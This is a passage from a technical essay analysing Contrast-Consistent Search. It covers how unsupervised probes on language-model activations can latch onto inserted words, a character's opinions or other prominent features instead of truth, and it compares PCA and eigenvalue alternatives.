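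Schouten and Bloem note that probing datasets often have fewer texts than there are numbers in each activation. But activations can be linearly independent and still come close to cancelling out when combined. Fitting an arbitrary labelling may then take enormous weights, which ordinary training might never reach. The derivation therefore doesn't show that training will find every labelling a linear probe can express.

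### Many prompts and new questions

The condition fails when there is too much data. With 4,096 activation numbers and one wording, it can hold for at most 2,049 questions. It also fails in the standard set-up of Burns and colleagues, who trained on 8 to 13 wordings of each task at once and normalised each wording separately. With nine wordings, 600 questions produce 10,800 texts. Normalisation makes 18 sums equal zero, so the condition would require 10,782 activation numbers.

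A classic result gives a rough idea of what happens beyond this limit. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, explains how to count the ways in which a flat boundary through the origin can divide p points in N dimensions. If the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent, the number is

C(p, N) = 2 × [C(p − 1, 0) + C(p − 1, 1) + … + C(p − 1, N − 1)],

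where the terms in the brackets are binomial coefficients. This includes all 2^p labellings when p is at most N, and exactly half of them when p = 2N. When N is large, the share drops to almost nothing soon after that.

There are 10,800 texts, or about 2.6 per dimension. If they were randomly placed points, a linear probe almost certainly couldn't separate a given labelling, and its loss couldn't get close to zero. In the real data, though, the nine wordings of a question probably have similar activations, and a property of the question has the same value for all nine, which makes it easier to fit. A linear probe can also still fit a property that the activations represent along some direction, even without a guarantee that it can fit arbitrary labellings.

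A probe can also fit the training questions without learning a property. If someone labels 600 questions by flipping coins and finds weights that fit, those weights will match new coin flips on new questions about half the time, because the labels follow no pattern. A probe for "begins with Are" will work on new questions only if the activations encode that information linearly.

The loss on new questions is therefore more informative than the loss on training questions, because it can reveal that a probe has only memorised its training data. Roger did find high losses on new questions. But if the activations represent both truth and another property in a suitable form, Theorem 1 also applies to new questions, and a probe for either property can have a loss near zero. For the same reason, Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest training loss, but this does not guarantee that they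 kept the one that found truth.

More flexible probes are less limited in which properties they can fit. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on activations from LLaMA 30b, using pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Their reported results use a small neural network with 100 hidden units instead of a linear probe. At the three layers reported, the total loss was between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%.

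At the last layer, this probe gave an average probability of 0.968 to statements without a negation and 0.035 to statements with one, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not" despite normalisation. Its output is close to the all-"Yes" labelling. Unlike a linear probe, a non-linear probe can fit that labelling on normalised training data, because subtracting the average leaves other differences between the two groups, such as their spread. At the eighth-last layer, the averages were 0.389 and 0.601, so the probe had found something else, but its accuracy was no better than chance.

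### A similar result for disentangled features

Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to an earlier one about unsupervised learning. Researchers had hoped that models trained on unlabelled images would learn disentangled representations, in which each number tracks one factor, such as an object's shape, size or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such representations without labels is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data.

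Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each follow a standard normal distribution and together determine an image. Define two new factors, u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are also independent and standard normal, and they determine z₁ and z₂. A process that starts from u₁ and u₂ can therefore generate the same images with the same probabilities. But changing z₁ alone changes both u₁ and u₂, so a representation that separates one pair of factors mixes up the other. Someone who sees only the images cannot tell which pair generated them.

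The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors, provided they have a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to mix the factors so that every new factor depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same.

Both proofs construct an alternative solution that fits the available evidence as well as the intended one. The result of Locatello and colleagues is broader because it covers every method that uses only the images. Theorem 1 covers only the CCS loss, so a different loss might still separate truth from some of the alternatives. But Theorem 1 is more severe in another way, because the CCS loss permits any answers, including random ones, whereas the mixed factors in the other proof must still reproduce the same images.

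Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that a method with the right biases might still succeed by exploiting the structure in real images. They tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without labels.

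### When a permissive loss can still work

A defender of CCS can likewise accept both theorems, because Burns and colleagues were talking about features in a language model, and a list of coin flips is not one. A trained model represents some properties clearly and others weakly or not at all. If truth is the only clearly represented property that takes opposite values in the two texts of a pair, CCS may find it reliably even though its loss rules out almost no properties.

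Schouten and Bloem similarly expect any yes-or-no property to be consistent in this sense. They see this as an advantage because CCS could then search for properties other than truth. The choice of contrast pairs specifies which property to search for, and ideally the pairs differ only in that property.

They also provide some evidence for this by calculating how strongly the two activations in a pair oppose each other along different directions. On the Amazon reviews, where the starting point hardly affected accuracy, the opposition was much stronger along one direction than along the rest. On datasets such as SNLI, where the starting point mattered more, several directions were closer in strength. CCS seems to work best when the data and the model leave it only one good candidate direction.

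I think this defence is sound, but it gives up the original reason for trusting CCS.

If the loss doesn't single out truth, only experiments with labels can show that CCS finds it. High accuracy would not be enough, since a probe for what people believe could be just as accurate. To tell which property a probe has found, researchers need a second property whose value they know for every question. Farquhar and colleagues created such properties by inserting random words and a character's opinions into the prompts.

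## How a linear probe learns an inserted word or opinion

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", into the prompts. In another, they inserted the opinion of an imaginary expert named Alice. Probes trained without labels often learned the inserted property instead of the answer to the question. This is puzzling at first because both halves of a contrast pair contain the same inserted text, so a probe that only detected that text would be inconsistent.

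### Banana and Shed

The ordinary prompt contained an IMDb film review, then "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is", followed by "positive" in one text of the pair and "negative" in the other. In the changed version, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. The word therefore gave no information about the review.

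They ran these prompts through Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and recorded the last token's activations at layer 30 of 80. In the changed prompts, this token was part of the inserted word.

The researchers compared CCS with two methods that don't use negation consistency. Both start from the difference between the two activations in each pair. PCA on differences finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then classifies each pair by whether its score along that direction is positive or negative. The other method, k-means, sorts the differences into two groups, with each difference close to its group's average. As in the original experiments, the researchers used labels only to decide which side meant "positive", so accuracy could not fall below 50%.

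Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all 50 runs. For CCS, the seed determines only the probe's starting weights. Burns and colleagues had kept the run with the lowest loss.

All three methods had high ground-truth accuracy with the ordinary prompts, but it fell to about 50% when the words were inserted. With the inserted words, PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews with high accuracy. The CCS results varied by seed, and a substantial number of probes matched the inserted word on every review.

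In an interview with Vikrant Varma, the paper's joint first author, Filan (2024) pointed out that some other CCS probes still seemed to follow the sentiment, and that many followed neither the sentiment nor the word. Varma said the team had looked at how such probes sorted the examples but couldn't explain the groups. He guesses that the loss has many local minima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights improves, and that the starting point determines which one training reaches.

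Keeping the probe with the lowest loss would probably have made things worse. Varma recalled that the probes with lower loss were the ones that followed the inserted word. One likely reason is that the confidence term penalises uncertainty, and "Banana" is easy to tell from "Shed", while some reviews are ambiguous.

Varma also suggested why two irrelevant words had such a large effect. Chinchilla was a fairly weak model trained only to predict text. When a random word appears in a text on the internet, what follows may also be strange, such as the same word over and over, so a model has to take the word into account to predict the text well. Varma expected such words to have less effect on models trained further to follow instructions.

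The results for other models and datasets partly support this. Farquhar and colleagues also tested T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had used, and T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned version of it. Besides the reviews, they used BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and DBpedia, where the task is to choose which of two topics fits a text.

- **Chinchilla:** The pattern on BoolQ was similar to the one on film reviews, although accuracy was not high even without the inserted words. On DBpedia, the effect was weaker. The correct answer was the most prominent feature and the inserted word came second, so PCA and k-means still did well. CCS found the correct answer with some seeds and the word with others.
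- **T5-11B:** The film reviews and BoolQ gave similar results to Chinchilla's, with lower accuracies. On DBpedia, all the unsupervised methods were near chance, but a probe trained with labels could solve the task.
- **T5-FLAN-XXL:** The inserted words had less effect, and unsupervised methods could still recover the correct answers. But even here, some CCS probes learned the word.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) reproduced the main effect. In its version of the experiment, the direction of greatest variation again separated "Banana" from "Shed".

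### Alice's opinion

In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted an opinion, which is more likely to appear in a real dataset than a stray "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." The review was followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The prompt then included the question "What do you think?" and ended with "I think it is positive" in one text of the pair and "I think it is negative" in the other.

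On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment. CCS no longer gave different results for different random seeds. A plot of the activation differences showed two main groups, one for each of Alice's opinions, and each divided into smaller groups for positive and negative reviews. Farquhar and colleagues observed that Alice's opinion was much more prominent than the sentiment, even though the two were uncorrelated.

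The researchers found the same problem at every other layer of Chinchilla they tested, so the effect doesn't depend on the choice of layer. They also found a broadly similar pattern on BoolQ and DBpedia and in the two T5 models.

The inserted opinion again affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models. A single sentence about Alice's view had too little effect to show clearly, so the researchers used five, adding, for example, that she was sure "you" thought so too. Even then, CCS's results varied more with the random seed than they did on the other models. In a separate test with zero to seven such sentences, the methods tracked Alice's view after one sentence on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several on T5-FLAN-XXL. The researchers suspect that instruction training made the model more robust and so raised the number of sentences needed.

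### Why the inserted word should have cancelled out

Sam Marks, who had studied how language models represent truth, at first doubted that the results were possible. A probe that output 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed" would give both texts in a pair the same probability, so it would be as inconsistent as possible and couldn't choose between the two answers.

The puzzle applies equally to PCA and k-means. They use only the difference between the two activations, and subtracting one from the other removes anything that is the same in both texts.

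The probe in Theorem 1 avoids this problem by combining the property with the answer word. Here it would give a high probability to texts that pair "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and a low probability to the rest. Rohin Shah, another of the paper's authors, replied to Marks that CCS had learned a probe of this kind.

This is an XOR feature, which depends only on whether two other features match or differ. A linear probe can't compute an XOR feature from the two features alone. Suppose the two features are f and g, each coded as +1 or −1, and the probe's score is αf + βg + c. The scores for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2c, and so do the scores for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). To detect whether f and g match, the probe would need positive scores for the first pair and negative scores for the second, so 2c would have to be both positive and negative.

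The language model must therefore have done the combining itself, in one of its non-linear steps, before the probe saw the activations.

### Truth and the inserted word take the same form

A little algebra shows how a combined feature gets through both normalisation and subtraction. For each text, define three numbers:

- s is +1 if the review is positive and −1 if it is negative.
- l is +1 if the text says "positive" and −1 if it says "negative".
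- b is +1 if the inserted word is "Banana" and −1 if it is "Shed".

The product of two such numbers is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so it is equivalent to an XOR with the sign reversed. The text is true when its answer matches the review, so its truth value is s·l. The corresponding product for the inserted word is b·l. The table gives both products for each kind of pair, with the "positive" text first.

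| Review | Inserted word | Truth, s·l | Word and answer, b·l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Positive | Shed | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Negative | Banana | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Negative | Shed | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |

Both products change sign within every pair. Truth is also an XOR feature, of the review's sentiment and the answer word, so CCS can work only if models store at least one XOR feature in a form a linear probe can read.

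Now suppose the activations are a sum of five parts, each with its own direction:

φ = l·u + s·v + s·l·t + b·w + b·l·r

The direction u encodes the answer word, v the sentiment, w the inserted word, t truth, and r the product of the inserted word and the answer word. Each direction is a vector with as many entries as the activations.

Half the reviews are positive and half have "Banana", so s and b both average zero. Assume they also have no correlation with each other. Among the "positive" texts, where l is +1, every term except l·u averages out and the mean is u. Among the "negative" texts the mean is −u. Subtracting these means gives

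φ̃(x⁺) = s·(v + t) + b·(w + r)

φ̃(x⁻) = s·(v − t) + b·(w − r)

and the difference between the two is

φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) = 2(s·t + b·r).

Normalisation has removed the answer word, u. Subtraction has removed the sentiment, v, and the inserted word, w, because they are the same in both texts. But r remains, and it appears in exactly the same way as t. PCA and k-means receive only the difference left by the subtraction, which doesn't identify s as the property the researchers wanted.

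A CCS probe can also use r. If r is not a weighted sum of v, t and w, some weights θ give a score of 10 along r and zero along the other three. Let b in the formula now stand for the inserted word, and set the probe's own constant to zero. The "positive" text then scores 10b and the "negative" text −10b. For a positive review followed by "Shed", the scores are −10 and 10, so the probe classifies the review as negative with high confidence. The loss is close to zero for every review.

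The formula leaves out some possible terms, such as s·b·l, which would add a third candidate to the difference. A probe that used this term would output "positive" for positive reviews with "Banana" and negative reviews with "Shed". It would score 50% on both the sentiment and the inserted word, so it may account for some of the unexplained CCS probes.

Shah pointed out that stronger normalisation, the obvious remedy, could also remove the truth feature that CCS is supposed to find. That feature is itself a product with the answer word, so a step that removed all such products would remove it too.

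*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes sorting the texts into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. With this change, the direction of greatest variation separated positive from negative reviews instead of "Banana" from "Shed".

The formula shows why this can work. If one cluster contains all the "Banana" reviews, b is always +1 there, so its "positive" texts average u + w + r and its "negative" texts average −u + w − r. Subtracting these averages removes r and leaves a difference of 2s·t within each pair. If the clusters followed sentiment instead, the same subtraction would remove t and leave 2b·r, so the method helps only when the clusters follow the unwanted property.

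### What the "Alice" probe reads

The same algebra applies to the second experiment, with b = +1 if Alice thinks the review is positive and b = −1 if she thinks it is negative. The product b·l is +1 when the last word of the text agrees with her, which is also when that word matches the "positive" or "negative" in the sentence about her.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the probe may track the opinion of a simulated character or may only detect whether two words match. Their results fit both explanations equally well. An experiment in which Alice expressed her view without using either word could help distinguish them.

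Varma raised a third possibility in the interview with Filan. According to the prompt, everyone copies Alice, so the model will probably predict a final word that agrees with her. The probe may detect whether the final word matched that prediction. That would be a more direct failure of CCS, since the method is meant to recover the truth when the model's output is misleading.

The objection to CCS holds under all three explanations, because in each case the probe has low loss and its output doesn't depend on the review. But only the first would show that CCS can pick up someone else's beliefs, so this experiment is weak evidence for that more worrying claim. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave Alice a general bias without stating her opinion of the specific text, which avoids the repeated word.

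### Marks's test for XOR features

The derivation assumes that the activations contain a term such as b·l·r. For Chinchilla, the CCS probes that matched the inserted word on every review are good evidence that they do. An unsupervised search would be very unlikely to find exactly the researchers' random split unless the activation differences encoded it, even though a probe with enough weights can fit arbitrary answers.

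Shah thought language models might commonly combine features in this way, though he did not expect it for every pair of features. Marks found the idea very implausible and set out to refute it in January 2024.

Marks used statements about cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and negated ones, such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States". Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Each statement had three simple features: which name it began with, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. The most important test was the XOR of the name and "not", because a model has no obvious reason to compute it.

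Marks ran the texts through LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, and recorded the layer 14 activations at the final full stop. Marks then trained linear probes with labels on 80% of the texts and tested them on the other 20%. Testing on new texts was essential because there were about 2,400 training texts and 5,120 numbers in each activation, so a linear probe could probably have fitted almost any labels on the training set.

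A probe's accuracy on an XOR feature should also be compared with 75% rather than with chance. When the four combinations of two features are equally common, a linear probe can get three of them right by separating one from the rest, even if there is no XOR direction. Marks's probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the XOR features, including the one for the name and "not".

In a second test, closer to CCS, Marks subtracted one average from the negated statements and another from the rest, as normalisation does with the two answer words. After this, no linear probe could detect "not" accurately, but probes could still detect the XOR of "not" with the name and with truth, just as b·l·r and s·l·t remain in the derivation. Marks also found XOR features that probes could detect in texts that ended with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

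Other researchers looked for XOR features elsewhere, with mixed results. One attempt used a different model and 100,000 Amazon reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" added at the front. In preliminary results, probes reached over 90% accuracy on the name and on the sentiment, but at most 75% on their XOR, which is no better than the baseline. In Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters, accuracy on an XOR feature rose above 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

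The strongest version of the claim, that a model makes the XOR of any set of its features linearly readable, can't be true. With n independent features, there are about 2ⁿ such combinations. Another researcher used a theorem by Forster to show that the number of activation dimensions must grow exponentially with n, roughly as 2^(n/2). By that bound, the 5,120 dimensions in LLaMA-2-13B could make every XOR readable for at most 24 features, and a language model surely represents far more. The objection to CCS requires only that the model combine the answer word with some prominent property of the question.

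### Useful computation or by-product

Shah's first suggestion was that a model stores XOR features, such as whether "Banana" goes with "positive", because they are useful. If a model stores f, g and f·g along three separate directions, later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of f and g as a weighted sum, c₀ + c₁f + c₂g + c₃f·g. For example, a model needs an XOR with "not" to work out the truth of a negated sentence. Early layers may also compute many combinations before it is clear which ones later layers will need.

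Marks found this hard to believe for features as arbitrary as the name and "not", and gave more weight to the idea that XOR features are by-products. It is useful for a model to compute other things that depend on two features, such as whether a first name and a surname together identify a famous person. In the ±1 coding, "both f and g" equals ¼(1 + f + g + f·g). If a model stores this value along its own direction, as well as f and g, a linear probe can also read f·g, which equals 4 × (both f and g) − 1 − f − g.

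Another researcher proposed that the features interfere with each other. Suppose the model represents f in its activations slightly differently depending on g, using the direction e + d when g is +1 and e − d when g is −1. The activations then contain f·(e + g·d) = f·e + f·g·d. If d is linearly independent of the other feature directions, a linear probe can read the XOR feature f·g from it, even though no part of the model computes an XOR for any purpose. Varma gives a similar account in the interview, in which the model receives "Banana" and an answer word and starts some computation that depends on both.

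Marks tested whether high-dimensional networks produce XOR features by accident, without doing any useful computation. After he shuffled LLaMA-2-13B's weights, linear probes could still detect the name and "not", but they did no better than the 75% baseline on the XOR of the two. This suggests that training matters. But another researcher found that small random networks do make XOR features readable if each input feature appears many times over, as it often does in a real language model, so XOR features may still arise partly by accident.

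More recently, *Compressed Computation* (2025) described a small network in which XOR features are readable as a by-product. The paper also addresses another of Marks's worries. Suppose a probe learns to detect f from examples in which g is always +1. In those examples f and f·g are identical, so the probe may rely on both. If it relies on them equally, its score is proportional to f + f·g, which is zero whenever g is −1. Probes trained on one kind of text should then fail completely on another, but in practice they often transfer fairly well. Marks's truth probe, trained only on statements beginning with "Alice:", also worked on statements beginning with "Bob:".

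In the small network, a probe needs much larger weights to read an XOR feature than a simple one, with the largest weight about 13.3 for the XOR feature and 4 for the simple feature. Many training methods penalise large weights, so a probe that could use either feature will tend to use the simple one. LLaMA-2-13B seems to have a similar imbalance. When the directions in Marks's data are ranked by variation, "not" was visible along the first and the name along the third, but their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards.

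This imbalance protects ordinary probes but not CCS. Normalisation removes the answer word, and the comparison within each pair cancels every simple feature of the question. The only features left are products of a question feature and the answer word. Truth is one of these products, but CCS may find another instead.

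## Why the search returns the most prominent feature

Truth and agreement with Alice both change sign within every contrast pair, so negation consistency alone can't determine which of them a probe finds. Most of the evidence suggests that the deciding factor is prominence, meaning how much the activations vary along a feature's direction.

### Similar accuracy without the loss

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with two simpler methods that use the same contrast pairs but no consistency loss. One was PCA on differences, and the other was a clustering variant that looks for a direction along which the differences form two separate groups. Averaged over the same five models as before, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, PCA 69.2% and the clustering variant 69.8%.

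An analysis from May 2023 found that PCA and clustering achieve 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy, and concluded that the contrast pairs account for most of that accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues cite this analysis and largely agree with it. In their tests with ordinary prompts, PCA and k-means matched or outperformed CCS across the layers of Chinchilla.

Guessing already gets 50%, so the percentages make the methods look closer than they are. Above that baseline, PCA achieves 91% of CCS's gain and the clustering variant 93%. The gap also differs between models. On T5, CCS scored 71.5% and PCA 66.7%, but on RoBERTa PCA did better, with 64.6% to CCS's 62.1%. On T0, which the averages leave out, CCS scored 77.6% and PCA 58.9%.

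Farquhar and colleagues also checked how often CCS and PCA give the same answer. Two methods that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated errors should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. In every case the researchers tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts. They conclude that the consistency condition probably has little effect.

But two methods can agree this often just because the same questions are hard for both. Suppose 20% of the reviews are so ambiguous that both methods can only guess, and both get all the others right. Each method is then 90% accurate, and they agree on 80% + 10% = 90% of the reviews, even though their guesses are unrelated.

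Some algebra shows that PCA on differences also rewards consistency, although Farquhar and colleagues write that PCA ignores the consistency structure entirely.

### What PCA on differences rewards

Choose a direction, and let y be the score of the "Yes" text along it and z the score of the "No" text. PCA on differences looks for the direction, among all those of length one, along which y − z varies most. Normalisation makes y and z each average zero, so

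Var(y − z) = E[y²] + E[z²] − 2E[yz],

where E stands for the average over all questions. Schouten and Bloem credit Nora Belrose and colleagues with pointing out this breakdown.

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term, −2E[yz], is positive when the two scores tend to have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A pair with scores 2 and −2 contributes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 to the variance, while a pair with scores 2 and 2 contributes 4 + 4 − 8 = 0.

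A high value in one part can also make up for a low value in the other. A pair with scores 4 and 0 contributes 16 + 0 + 0 = 16, as much as the perfectly opposed pair. A probe with these scores would output about 0.98 and 0.5, which is far from consistent.

Suppose the activations encode truth with an amplitude of 1 and Alice's opinion with an amplitude of 3, along perpendicular directions. Half the reviews are positive, and Alice's opinion is unrelated to the sentiment. The activations also encode whether the review is long or short, with an amplitude of 10, and this length is the same in both texts of a pair.

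| Feature | Scores in a pair (or both signs reversed) | Confidence part | Consistency part | Variance of y − z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 and −1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Alice's opinion | 3 and −3 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Length of the review | 10 and 10 | 200 | −200 | 0 |

The consistency part eliminates the length of the review, which is by far the most prominent feature in the activations here, but it doesn't favour truth over Alice's opinion. Both features have exactly opposite scores within each pair, and the opinion has the higher consistency part only because its scores are larger.

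PCA returns the opinion direction alone rather than a mixture of truth and opinion. At an angle α from the truth direction towards the opinion direction, the variance is 4cos²α + 36sin²α = 4 + 32sin²α, which is largest at 90 degrees. The opinion direction predicts Alice's view every time and the sentiment half the time, as in the experiment on Chinchilla. If the amplitudes were swapped, PCA would return the truth direction.

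The amplitude of truth also depends on the balance of answers in the data. If 90% of the correct answers are "Yes", the variance along the truth direction after normalisation is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 36% of its value in a balanced dataset. A feature that is less prominent than truth in balanced data could then become more prominent. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that such imbalance can make CCS and similar methods fail.

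### The same example with CCS

This example uses a CCS probe with weight w₁ on truth and w₂ on Alice's opinion, and leaves out the length of the review and the constant b. For a positive review, the "Yes" text scores w₁ + 3w₂ if Alice also thinks it is positive and w₁ − 3w₂ if she disagrees. The "No" text always gets the negative of that score, so the two probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are.

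The consistency penalty is therefore zero for every choice of w₁ and w₂, so only the confidence term and the starting weights affect the result.

When 3|w₂| is greater than |w₁|, Alice's opinion determines the sign of the score, so the probe agrees with her on every question. If the starting direction is random, this happens about 80% of the time. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, then makes the larger contribution grow and the smaller one shrink, because opposing contributions leave the probe's outputs on some questions close to 0.5. In this example, about 80% of runs would end up with Alice's opinion and 20% with truth.

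This may be why the results of CCS varied with the random seed in the "Banana" experiment. Keeping the run with the lowest loss can also select the wrong probe. A probe for the opinion needs only a third of the weight to reach the same confidence, so it will usually have a lower loss after the same amount of training.

Real activations contain thousands of dimensions, noise and features that don't flip cleanly, so the 80% figure itself has no wider significance.

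### Untrained probes

In the example, a probe already gives an answer to every question before training starts. An untrained probe would classify the sentiment correctly about 60% of the time on average, or 90% if truth were the feature with the amplitude of 3. The accuracy of random probes therefore roughly measures how prominent truth is.

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger tested probes with random, untrained weights on UnifiedQA and GPT-J as a baseline. Their accuracy averaged about 75% on some easy datasets.

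Random probes average above 50% partly because each is scored on the better of its two readings. But a probe that is right half the time under one reading is also right half the time under the other, so this choice alone can't produce a 75% score. Many random directions must already sort these questions partly by their correct answers.

Collin Burns agreed in the comments on Roger's post that future work should use random probes as a baseline. Burns saw the result as further evidence that accurate directions can be prominent. Burns did not find it very surprising for UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, or for easy datasets such as film reviews, and doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets. Burns also objected to the description of CCS as better than random "but not by a huge margin", since going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors.

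Later data partly support Burns's doubt. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, tested random probes on five datasets using activations from three models. On DeBERTa, random probes averaged 72.9% accuracy, less than 5 points below CCS, which averaged 77.4%. On GPT-Neo, random probes averaged only 56.0%, but CCS did no better, averaging 55.1%.

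### Loss and accuracy come apart

Roger infers from the high CCS loss on new questions that CCS succeeds because it finds which part of the activations contains relevant information, not because the direction it finds behaves like truth. The runs already used a small penalty on large weights, and removing it made the loss on new questions much higher and lowered accuracy somewhat.

Burns replied that the difference between training and test questions matters less for a method that needs no labels. If people want answers to questions that no human can answer, they can include those questions in the training data. Burns regards CCS mainly as a way to cluster texts and cares more about the clusters' accuracy than about the loss.

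This reply is reasonable if the goal is accuracy and someone can measure it. But where nobody knows the answers, the loss is one of the few things anyone can check. A low training loss means little, because a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of a small enough dataset.

Fry and colleagues show how misleading a probe's confidence can be. They applied CCS to UnifiedQA on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. With activations from the decoder, the probe's answers were 98% accurate even though its outputs clustered around 0.5. With activations from the encoder, the probe was much more confident but only 52% accurate. They recommend that researchers stop interpreting the outputs as probabilities.

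### Consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem tested whether the confidence term steers the probe towards directions with high variance. They measured how closely the probe's weights aligned with the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most.

The reported results for film reviews are averages over 30 starting points. Probes trained only for consistency had almost no weight along the first few principal components, and adding the confidence term increased that weight. Probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first component. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, and two random vectors with this many dimensions would have a similarity close to 0.

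Consistency alone is a poor guide because it can favor a direction that carries no information about the question. Suppose the activations hardly vary along some direction, so both texts in a pair score 0.01. Their probabilities are both about 0.5025, and the consistency penalty is 0.000025. Along a more informative direction, the texts might score 3 and −2.5. Their probabilities are then about 0.953 and 0.076, and the penalty is about 0.0008, over 30 times higher.

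Schouten and Bloem conclude that contrast consistency should be judged in relative terms, with the sum y + z small compared with y and z themselves. The confidence term helps by keeping the probe away from directions where all the scores are tiny, but it also biases the probe towards high-variance directions when the feature the researchers want is less prominent.

### An eigenvalue problem in place of the loss

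Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS loss with a calculation that finds the direction exactly, without step-by-step training. Their main version compares the variance of y − z with the variance of the separate scores and subtracts one from the other:

E[(y − z)²] − (E[y²] + E[z²]) = −2E[yz].

This is the consistency part of the PCA formula on its own. Using y + z instead gives 2E[yz], so minimising it gives the same direction.

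To find the direction, put the normalised activations of the "Yes" texts in a matrix X⁺, with one row per question, and those of the "No" texts in a matrix X⁻. Then calculate

M = −(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺),

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. An eigenvector of M is a direction v that M only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that Mv = μv for some number μ, the eigenvalue. M is symmetric, so it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other, and a standard algorithm calculates them all. Among directions of length one, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue also has the largest total of −2yz over all the questions.

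This method has no random starting weights, so it gives the same result every time. In the example with Alice, the eigenvalues per question are 18 for the opinion, 2 for truth and −200 for the length of the review, as listed in the table's consistency column.

A second version divides the variances instead of subtracting them. The ratio E[(y − z)²] / (E[y²] + E[z²]) is at most 2, which it reaches when z is always −y. Dividing by the variance removes the advantage of larger scores, so truth and Alice's opinion both reach 2 in the example, and the ratio favors neither.

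Schouten and Bloem compared both versions with CCS on nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. On datasets where CCS reached nearly the same accuracy from every starting point, both versions matched that accuracy almost exactly. Where CCS was less stable, their accuracy usually fell between its best and worst runs.

PCA on differences did much worse in three cases where the researchers used the activations at the full stop after the answer.

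| Dataset | CCS (median) | PCA on differences | Eigenvalue method (subtraction) | Best of PCA's first five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 93% | 94% (fourth) |
| Cities and countries | 98% | 51% | 99% | 97% (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% | 92% (second) |

PCA found a direction for truth in each dataset but ranked another direction above it. Schouten and Bloem think this other direction probably had high overall variance. Dropping the confidence part of the formula was enough to rank the truth direction first. This is good evidence that consistency matters, since the consistency part removed a prominent feature that PCA had kept.

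### What the eigenvalues reveal

Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the two texts in a pair oppose each other along the corresponding direction. If the pairs differ in only one feature, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it is on the Amazon reviews.

The eigenvalues were consistently more spread out on the datasets where CCS was less reliable. Schouten and Bloem conclude that CCS varies so much on these datasets because the contrast pairs don't isolate a single feature.

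Each question in COPA, the dataset about cause and effect, describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. CCS usually did about as well as guessing on these questions, though its best run at the answer token reached 68%. Two eigenvalues stood out, so Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions with the most extreme scores along the first direction.

The direction seemed to track how bad each option was. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the option in which the guests went hungry scored 3.23, and the one in which they were gracious scored −2.25. When the options were possible causes of a shirt shrinking, pouring bleach on it scored 1.69, and putting it in the dryer, the correct answer, scored −2.16.

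The second direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. So the model did represent something close to truth, but sentiment was more prominent.

I find this result more worrying than the "Banana" experiment because nobody inserted the competing feature. It came from the ordinary content of a dataset that Burns and colleagues had used to test CCS. The result also shows the limits of the eigenvalue method, since Schouten and Bloem needed the correct answers to confirm that the second direction was the useful one.

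A single large eigenvalue doesn't prove that the corresponding feature is truth either. In the example with Alice, the opinion's eigenvalue is nine times that of truth, so the data would appear to isolate one feature clearly. Researchers can use the eigenvalues to detect competing features, but not to identify what any of them represents.

### How much weight to put on consistency

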